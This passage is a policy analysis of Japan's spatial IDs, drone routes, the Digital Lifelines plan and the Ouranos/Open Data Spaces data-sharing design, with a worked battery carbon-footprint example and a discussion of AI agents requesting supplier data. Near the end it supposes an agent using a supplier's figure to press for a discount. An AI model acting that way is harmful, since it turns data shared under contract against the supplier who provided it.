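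Adoption within Japan is the harder problem. In September 2025, METI/IPA's *第11回 4次元時空間情報基盤アーキテクチャ検討会 事務局資料* (2025) acknowledged that trials had revealed the cost of digitizing data and that no field currently needed to replace its existing system with spatial IDs. Spatial IDs should be advantageous when several fields share data, but the officials had no concrete example. By March 2026 they could list several organizations using the IDs on their own initiative, including the city of Takamatsu and the construction company Takenaka.

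METI/IPA's *第12回 4次元時空間情報基盤アーキテクチャ検討会 議事録* (2026), the minutes of that month's meeting, explain why this has not spread faster. Companies would use the data if it existed, but no single company can afford to produce it for a wide area. Takayuki Miyauchi, whose company Geolonia built Takamatsu's system, had struggled to repeat that success elsewhere. Takamatsu had known which problems it wanted to solve, while some other cities had come to treat installing the system as the goal. Ryosuke Shibasaki, a specialist in spatial information, thought cities should attach the codes whenever they create data, because making the codes available would not be enough.

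METI's representative agreed that use of the codes had not yet progressed far. He saw a new purpose for them in AI models that must link different kinds of data, such as images, maps and sensor readings, to the same place. The group then ended its regular meetings because the specification was largely complete.

### The plan for digital lifelines

During the panel's discussions in February 2023, METI promised a long-term plan that would treat digital infrastructure somewhat like railways or highways. According to METI, three government bodies approved the Comprehensive Plan for Digital Lifelines in June 2024. The plan covers about ten years and is meant to keep deliveries, transport and disaster relief going in places that are losing population and workers.

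METI's *「空間ID」による4次元時空間情報の流通・利活用の促進に向けて* (2026) divides the plan into hardware, software and rules. The hardware includes communications networks and hubs where vehicles meet, and the software includes 3D maps, spatial IDs and the data exchange systems of the Ouranos Ecosystem. Agile governance appears under rules, with a note that it concerns responsibility for accidents in the age of AI.

The research funder NEDO paid for much of the early development. It started with drone routes, digital management of infrastructure, and roads that support self-driving vehicles, according to DRONE's *NEDO、デジタルライフライン構築に向けた産業DX基盤整備事業でドローン航路領域など4件の実施予定先を決定* (2024).

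### Drone routes

A drone route is a three-dimensional corridor where several companies can fly drones using shared services. It usually follows a river or a power line, where few people are below. Until now, every drone company has had to survey its own route, assess the risks and negotiate with local people and authorities. DRONE.jp reported that a route operator does this work once for all of them. In a trial in Chichibu in February 2025, a local company acted as the route operator and managed a landing site at a roadside rest area.

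Under METI's limits, a route does not give anyone exclusive airspace, and crewed aircraft have priority. A drone company must sign a contract with the route operator to use the services. Companies without a contract may fly there, but they must do all the preparation themselves and do not get the simpler paperwork. This weakens the idea of locking boxes in advance, because a reservation binds only those who have agreed to respect it.

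In July 2026, the consortium that develops the system reported to NEDO that a customer can now book a flight across routes run by different operators and pay one bill, with the software dividing the payment among the operators. The consortium has also written standard contract terms and manuals to accompany NEDO's guideline for route operators.

Drone companies still need permission for many flights, but the route simplifies the application. For flights beyond the pilot's sight over places with few or no people, the company can download documents on the aircraft's performance and the area where it might fall. The system also lists the local governments, police and fire services that the company has to inform. Officials should benefit too, because the applications will be more alike. Companies with a certified aircraft and a licensed pilot gain less. DRONE.jp described one such flight that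 needed no prior approval, although the operator still had to file a flight plan and notify other aircraft.

The first two routes opened on March 25, 2025. According to DRONE.jp, one runs for about 180 kilometers above the Tenryu River in Hamamatsu, and the other for about 150 kilometers above power lines around Chichibu, northwest of Tokyo. Commercial deliveries and inspections of power equipment were to start on some stretches. In Hamamatsu, the route operator Trajectory also planned river inspections.

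A test near Chichibu's Urayama Dam on March 19, 2026 simulated an earthquake response using several drone routes. One drone inspected power lines and the dam in a single flight, crossing from one route to another. Others carried supplies, including satellite phones for people cut off in the mountains. The consortium used the test to check its software and the proposed requirements for route operators. Its report does not give the number of regular flights, customers or accidents on either route.

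A registration system for drone routes should follow in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. An outside body would check whether an operator meets the standards. The consortium drafted criteria and tested the assessment before the government finished the rules, which is how DADC had hoped design and regulation would develop.

### Roads that support self-driving vehicles

For vehicles on the ground, the plan would add sensors and data services along the road that could share the processing load. METI official Noriaki Izumi argued for this in the panel's February 2023 minutes, saying that a smartphone handles about 0.3 gigabytes of data a day, while a self-driving car has to process 2 terabytes even at 20 kilometers per hour. He also cited a Waymo car that had stopped suddenly in San Francisco as a sign of the limits of relying on the vehicle alone.

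The government was then aiming for driverless transport services in about 50 places around fiscal 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal 2027. It also wanted trucks that could drive themselves on highways in fiscal 2025. In October 2025, IPA added a self-driving case, alongside one on drone routes, to its longer guide to using spatial IDs, *4次元時空間情報利活用のための空間IDガイドライン* (2026).

### Cost, demand and local acceptance

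The same panel raised most of the objections to this infrastructure before the government built it. Tomoyuki Furuya of Keio University said that supposedly unmanned services used so many people that wages took up most of the budget, and that there were too few vehicles for a national rollout. He asked how many places the government would pay for. Izumi had no figure and referred him to the coming long-term plan. The architecture is designed for one person eventually to supervise many drones, which would partly solve the wage problem, but the drones would first have to prove reliable enough.

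Shibasaki objected that nobody needs a drone to live, so the technology has to find a place in society. He also said the architecture showed companies and standards bodies but hardly any of the people the service would affect. Haniuda suggested asking whose existing costs a drone would replace, and judging trials by their value to people instead of by whether the drone flew. This is a good test for the routes. Power companies already pay for line inspections, so the Chichibu route is easier to justify than grocery delivery.

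Yoshiaki Ichikawa of Tama University thought the biggest problem was acceptance by residents. He said they would weigh the benefit against the risk of a drone landing on their house, and he wanted a system that passed on their complaints immediately. Inatani replied that different groups need to decide different questions. For example, residents and the drone company could agree on a route that avoids rare birds, but deciding what accident rate is acceptable requires wider democratic legitimacy. Route operators now handle local consultation, which saves the drone companies money. But the operators also sell access to the routes, so they have an interest in the outcome.

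### Targets, results and revisions

| Target | Latest reported result |
|---|---|
| 180 km of drone routes in fiscal 2024 | About 330 km at the opening in March 2025 |
| 50,000 km of drone routes in about ten years | The first 330 km are less than 1 percent of this |
| Full-scale use of autonomous vehicles in the suburbs of regional cities by fiscal 2025 | Drone routes in two areas, with commercial use planned on some stretches |
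| International standard for spatial IDs in fiscal 2027 | Drafts in March 2026 |

The distance targets come from DRONE.jp's account of the national plan, and the goal for the suburbs comes from the 2022 architecture. The first target was easy to exceed because a route above a river or power line needs little construction. Distance is also a poor measure of use. Counting flights and the staff hours they save would serve the plan better.

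There is little evidence so far that data from regular operations has changed a rule. NEDO's guideline for route operators first appeared in May 2025. The July 2025 edition followed a public consultation and left the main text unchanged, and the March 2026 draft of version 2.0 cites software changes as the reason for the revision. Trials have had more influence. They supplied new cases for the spatial ID guide, and the consortium used them to test its criteria for registering routes. The 2022 design had called for basing such revisions on accident and near-miss figures. The consortium's software can now combine near-miss reports with flight data, but neither the guideline's revision history nor the July 2026 report mentions a rule changed because of them.

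## Data sharing between companies, and its extension to AI

A company that sells an electric car battery in the European Union has to declare the battery's carbon footprint, much of which comes from suppliers several steps up the supply chain. The battery maker has no contract with most of these suppliers and may not know who they are. DADC and METI chose this problem as their first case of data sharing between companies. Their work on it led to the first service in the Ouranos Ecosystem, the name METI gave in April 2023 to its program for linking data and systems across companies, industries and borders.

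METI and IPA's *Guidelines on Data Integration Mechanisms in Supply Chains, Version β* (2024) concentrate on two duties in the EU's 2023 battery regulation. The first is to declare the carbon footprint of each battery model from each plant, in kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour the battery is expected to deliver over its life. The second is due diligence on raw materials, for which a company must document who supplied them, which country they came from and how they changed hands after extraction. Companies with sales below 40 million euros are generally exempt from the due diligence duty, but customers that are not exempt still ask their small suppliers for this information.

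Suppliers have good reasons to refuse to share data. A competitor can learn from a parts list how a product works, and a customer who learns where a supplier buys its materials could buy them there directly. But the suppliers all lose business if the battery cannot be sold in Europe, and a company gains little from having its own way of filling in the forms. In its July 2026 slides, IPA argued that companies should share the growing cost of regulation and invest the savings in areas where they compete.

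### One carbon figure

The guidelines include a worked example in which company A makes the finished product and uses two units of a part from company B:

1. A registers its product and asks B for the part's carbon figure. B sends a similar request to its own suppliers.
2. Each part contains 10 kilograms of a material that B buys from three sources. They supply 30, 20 and 50 percent of it, and report 4, 4 and 5 kilograms of CO2 per kilogram. The weighted average is 4.5, so the material accounts for 45 kilograms.
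3. B enters 20 kilograms for its own manufacturing, which an outside body audits if necessary. The total for the part is 65 kilograms.
4. B sends the total to A, which checks and approves it.
5. A counts the part twice, adds 100 kilograms for another component and 70 for its own manufacturing, and arrives at 300.

B keeps its parts list and part numbers private. The system issues a trace identifier for each product and purchased part and links these identifiers so that companies can pass a figure along the supply chain. B must agree to what it shares, and for legal compliance the guidelines limit sharing to the minimum content and the minimum number of users.

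A may still be able to work out B's own emissions from the total if it buys the same material from the same sources, because it can then estimate the 45 kilograms and subtract them. B also has a reason to underreport, because the guidelines include a procedure for finding parts with high emissions and asking the supplier to reduce them or looking for an alternative. This is why the outside audit matters. If B cannot answer, A may enter a substitute value from secondary data. Unless that value is fairly high, a supplier with high emissions could benefit from not answering.

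Due diligence is harder to reconcile with secrecy. In the basic procedure, each company passes a certificate to its customer without revealing who trades with whom. In an alternative procedure, the company at the end of the chain collects the trading relationships and the evidence and has them certified together. This makes checking easier but discloses the names suppliers may most want to protect.

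### Three ways to connect 100 companies

Companies could put all their data in a central store, build a separate link for each pair, or form a data space, in which each keeps its own data and exchanges it under common rules and protocols.

| Arrangement | Connections for 100 companies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Central store | 100 | One operator holds the data, and the others may come to depend on it |
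| Pairwise links | Up to 4,950 | Each pair has to build and maintain its own link |
| Data space | 100, through common protocols | Everyone has to agree on rules, identities and formats |

n companies form n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so 1,000 companies could need up to 499,500 links. They would need fewer if some pairs had no reason to exchange data, as with a maker of battery casings, which doesn't need to exchange data with every other company. A data space also saves more on software than on negotiation. Under the battery guidelines, buyers and suppliers still make agreements with each other before they exchange anything.

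The battery service is a compromise between these models. An intermediary runs the necessary software for small companies, which remain responsible for their data. Tsuda (2026) explained in *Why Open Dataspaces* that small companies often cannot afford to run the software themselves, and many of the suppliers further up the battery chain are small. Michitaka Tsuda is the chief architect of Japan's data space design and worked on METI's drone route policy before joining DADC.

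### Who runs the service and who checks it

The intermediary is the Automotive and Battery Traceability Center Association (ABtC), which the car and battery industries founded together. It launched the service with NTT Data in May 2024.

An intermediary raises the same worry as a central store, because suppliers have to ask whose interests it serves. IPA's slides present official certification as the answer. ABtC's May 2025 project summary states that the association has been certified as an operator of a "public-interest digital platform". Under the battery guidelines, any third party that handles the data should have an organization, procedures and governance that treat providers and users fairly. IPA's application guide sets out the criteria for certification, which is valid for a limited period. Operators have to apply to renew it, and they follow a separate procedure to change the details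 in a certified application.

This is one of several checks, and they cover different things:

| Subject | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon figures and due diligence | Independent certification bodies | A certificate that the company registers in the system |
| The platform operator | National certification scheme | Time-limited status, which ABtC has obtained |
| Apps that connect to the platform | ABtC | Approved tools for calculating carbon footprints |
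| A project as a model for others | METI | Public selection and the right to use a logo |

A certified operator can therefore pass on a wrong carbon figure, and METI's selection of a project does not replace an audit. ABtC took time to set up the checks on apps, and in May 2025 it was still waiting for detailed EU rules before settling the procedure.

DADC has since extended the battery guidelines to other supply chains. On October 30, 2026, IPA published version 2.0 of a common guide to data sharing between companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *企業間データ連携の共通手引き、IPAが2.0版 原則を6項目に再編し国の認定制度との関係を整理* (2026). The new version reorganizes the principles into six and clarifies how they relate to the national certification system.

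### The test with Catena-X

Japanese suppliers would gain little if they had to join another system for every foreign customer. IPA therefore tested a connection with Catena-X, a data network for the car industry that began in Europe. IPA's *Catena-X and Ouranos Ecosystem Successfully Demonstrate Data Space Interoperability* (2025) reported in March that the two sides had exchanged carbon footprint data for batteries.

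Their systems used different authentication methods, protocols and data structures. The engineers put a layer between them to bridge these differences, so neither side had to rebuild its system. Fujitsu and SAP played a key part, and the chemical company BASF contributed its experience with exchanging carbon data.

The test showed that the technical connection works, but it ran on a copy of ABtC's service, so it did not show how the connection would perform with real customers and daily traffic. The announcement does not give the number of companies, the volume of data or the error rate. IPA's vice commissioner, Mikiharu Shimizu, said the work had also raised operational and policy problems but did not name them. An obvious one is who is responsible for a wrong figure after it has passed from one network to the other.

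A later test dealt with another gap, control over data after the exchange. The telecommunications companies IIJ and NTT Docomo Business connected two data spaces, one from a NEDO-financed project and one based on Tractus-X, a European open-source package. According to Telecompaper's *IIJ and NTT Docomo Business demonstrate interoperability between data spaces*, they tested whether they could share data and still control how the recipient used it, and reported that reliable exchange was possible. クラウド Watch's *IIJとNTTドコモビジネス、異なるデータスペース間で信頼性を確保した相互接続実証を実施* (2026) reported that they had finished the test by July 2026.

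### Open Data Spaces

Japan also had several data space programs of its own that needed to work together. In October 2025, IPA agreed with the Data Society Alliance, the Robot Revolution & Industrial IoT Initiative and the University of Tokyo to promote a common specification. IPA's *Agreement to Jointly Promote the Dataspace Technical Concept As “Open Data Spaces”* (2025) changed the design's name from Ouranos Ecosystem Dataspaces to Open Data Spaces. Ouranos remained the name of METI's industrial program. "Open" means that the design does not depend on any one vendor or any one country's institutions, and companies do not have to make their data public.

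Open Data Spaces (ODS) has three main technical parts:

- **The reference model** describes the functions that a data space needs, in four layers for data, transactions, identity and meaning.
- **The protocols** turn the model into technical rules that let programs from different companies work together.
- **The middleware** is open-source software that implements the protocols, so that developers do not have to start from nothing.

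A developer building a chemical data service, for example, could use the model to choose functions, the protocols to make them compatible and the middleware to save work. IPA's *Publication of Artifacts for Open Data Spaces (ODS)* (2026) announced the release of all three on April 1, 2026, along with development kits and guidebooks. The partners agreed to refer to the model and protocols in their projects, but their agreement does not oblige every company to adopt them. The first version of the model, IPA's *Ouranos Ecosystem Dataspaces Reference Architecture Model (ODS-RAM V1)* (2025), explicitly states that it imposes no binding requirements. Tsuda wants companies to adopt the protocols gradually, as they find a use for them.

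The design comes closest to agile governance in separating recorded facts from their meaning. Tsuda describes a factory that records only whether a machine is running or stopped. After a quality problem, managers also want to know about abnormal vibration and overloads. With a conventional database, engineers would have to change the tables, move the old records and rewrite the software, whereas in ODS they would add the new categories to a separate model of meanings and leave the original records unchanged. Engineers could apply a regulator's new definition to old data in the same way, if someone had recorded the necessary facts.

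ODS does less to control what happens after a company hands over its data. Tsuda thinks such control is essential, because without it buyers would dictate the terms and companies with valuable data would stay away. But he thinks the market should choose the method of control, so ODS provides only the interfaces. A company that wants to stop a customer from reusing its data still needs a contract, additional technology or both.

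### Getting companies to join

The plan in IPA's July 2026 slides starts with a few hundred companies, mostly large ones affected by environmental rules. It then grows to 10,000, including small firms, and later to 1 million across Japan, though both figures have question marks after them. The planners wrote that companies could not easily be expected to join voluntarily, so the government would pay a larger share at first while the planners look for uses that would attract more companies. NEDO's *Project for the Development and Pilot of a Data Sharing System* (2026) gives a budget of 1.649 billion yen (roughly $11 million) for fiscal 2025, the first of three years.

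Participation is still near the bottom of that scale. About 500 companies were taking part in a large trial of a platform for data on chemicals in products, according to a September 2026 *Nikkei Business* feature sponsored by NTT Data. The platform was due to open fully in October. Kiyoto Furuta, who heads its consortium, said companies had been passing this information along by emailing Excel files, and compared the result to a game of telephone. ABtC's battery service had already been running for more than two years, and a semiconductor platform had started in April 2026, but the feature doesn't include user numbers for either.

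Naohiko Irie of Hitachi, who helps plan the public-private council behind the program, said at the same event that data spaces had to grow from hundreds of companies to thousands and tens of thousands, and that small firms were key. The first benefit for these firms may be keeping a customer, with savings coming later if several customers accept the same answer.

Some services can grow without recruiting so many companies, because a small group already holds the data. METI's *Ouranos Ecosystem* also lists an association that obtains half-hourly readings from about 80 million smart meters through the electricity transmission operators. The battery supply chain has no such group.

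### Why IPA turned to AI agents

IPA presented the April 2026 release as technology for the "Agentic AI Era", meaning AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Tsuda's argument begins with a shortage of data. He cites a 2024 projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers could use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. He also cites a NEDO estimate that the world produces about 17.5 zettabytes of useful, non-duplicate data a year, of which roughly 16 remain inside companies. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.)

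At a trade fair in October 2026, he put more weight on context. ASCII.jp's *AIが賢くなるだけでは企業は変わらない AIエージェントが仕事をする時代、企業のデータはどう守り、どう使うのか？* (2026) reports his view that existing AI models can already do much business work but lack knowledge that only the company has. He cited an MIT report in which 95 percent of companies' generative AI projects had produced no measurable financial return, and blamed the difficulty of giving AI this knowledge under proper control. The figure alone does not establish that cause, since a project can also fail because nobody needed it.

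The argument about context suits ODS better than the argument about training data. An agent that looks up a carbon figure needs one piece of information at a time, and the supplier can refuse the next request, whereas a developer who trains a model on the supplier's records keeps what the model has learned. Tsuda mentions research on making models "unlearn" data, but ODS does not prescribe a method.

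### What happens when an agent asks for data

The published design already allows for AI agents. Suppose company A from the battery example uses an agent to buy parts, and the agent asks B's system for the 65-kilogram figure. The system holds the request at the entrance while a separate program follows a chain of recorded relationships. The system releases the figure if the records show that the agent acts for A, that A has a current contract with B, and that the contract covers this part. If the contract has ended, the system refuses the request, even if the agent's login still works. According to Tsuda, the most critical principle is that an authenticated user is not necessarily trustworthy.

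Other measures are still plans or ideas:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Reference model, protocols and open-source software | Published in April 2026 |
| Access checks that can include agents | Part of the published design |
| Control over later use of data | Interfaces only, with the method left to the market |
| Trust services for agents | A later stage of the public-private plan, after those for people and businesses |
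| Identifiers that trace an agent's data and knowledge | Saito's proposal |
| Architecture for AI in industry | METI's request to DADC |

Saito made his proposal in IPA's March 2026 brochure, where he wrote that agents' mistakes will have larger effects because agents can do many kinds of work. He suggested something like My Number, Japan's personal identification number, to keep track of the data and knowledge behind each agent. He also expected that agents working together would need contracts and organization at least as strict as those between people or companies. He did not specify who would issue the identifiers, what they would contain or whether developers would have to use them.

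In the same brochure, the head of METI's information economy division, Moriya, asked DADC to devote that year to architecture for using AI in industry. He wanted systems that connect AI to data from industrial sites. The merged unit that replaced the center has AI in its name and mission. In October 2026, IPA described the unit's vision as a society in which anyone can use AI and data "safely and confidently". IPA's page lists ODS and the battery guidelines among the unit's work, but no specification for agent identifiers.

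If DADC builds all this, the records could show which agent requested B's figure, which company it acted for, and which contract allowed the request. This would be useful after an accident or a leak, including for deciding who is liable. But even if the request passed every check, the agent could then misread kilograms per part as kilograms per battery, or use the figure to press B for a discount, and the records would not show either.

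Knowing a model's training data has similar limits. It could help an investigator trace an error to a bad source or find data the developer had no right to use. But two models trained on the same data can behave differently, because developers also adjust them and give them different instructions. Predicting what an agent will do requires testing the agent itself in conditions close to its real work, and testing it again whenever its operator changes the model. Saito called for assessment and governance alongside the identifiers, but did not describe the tests.
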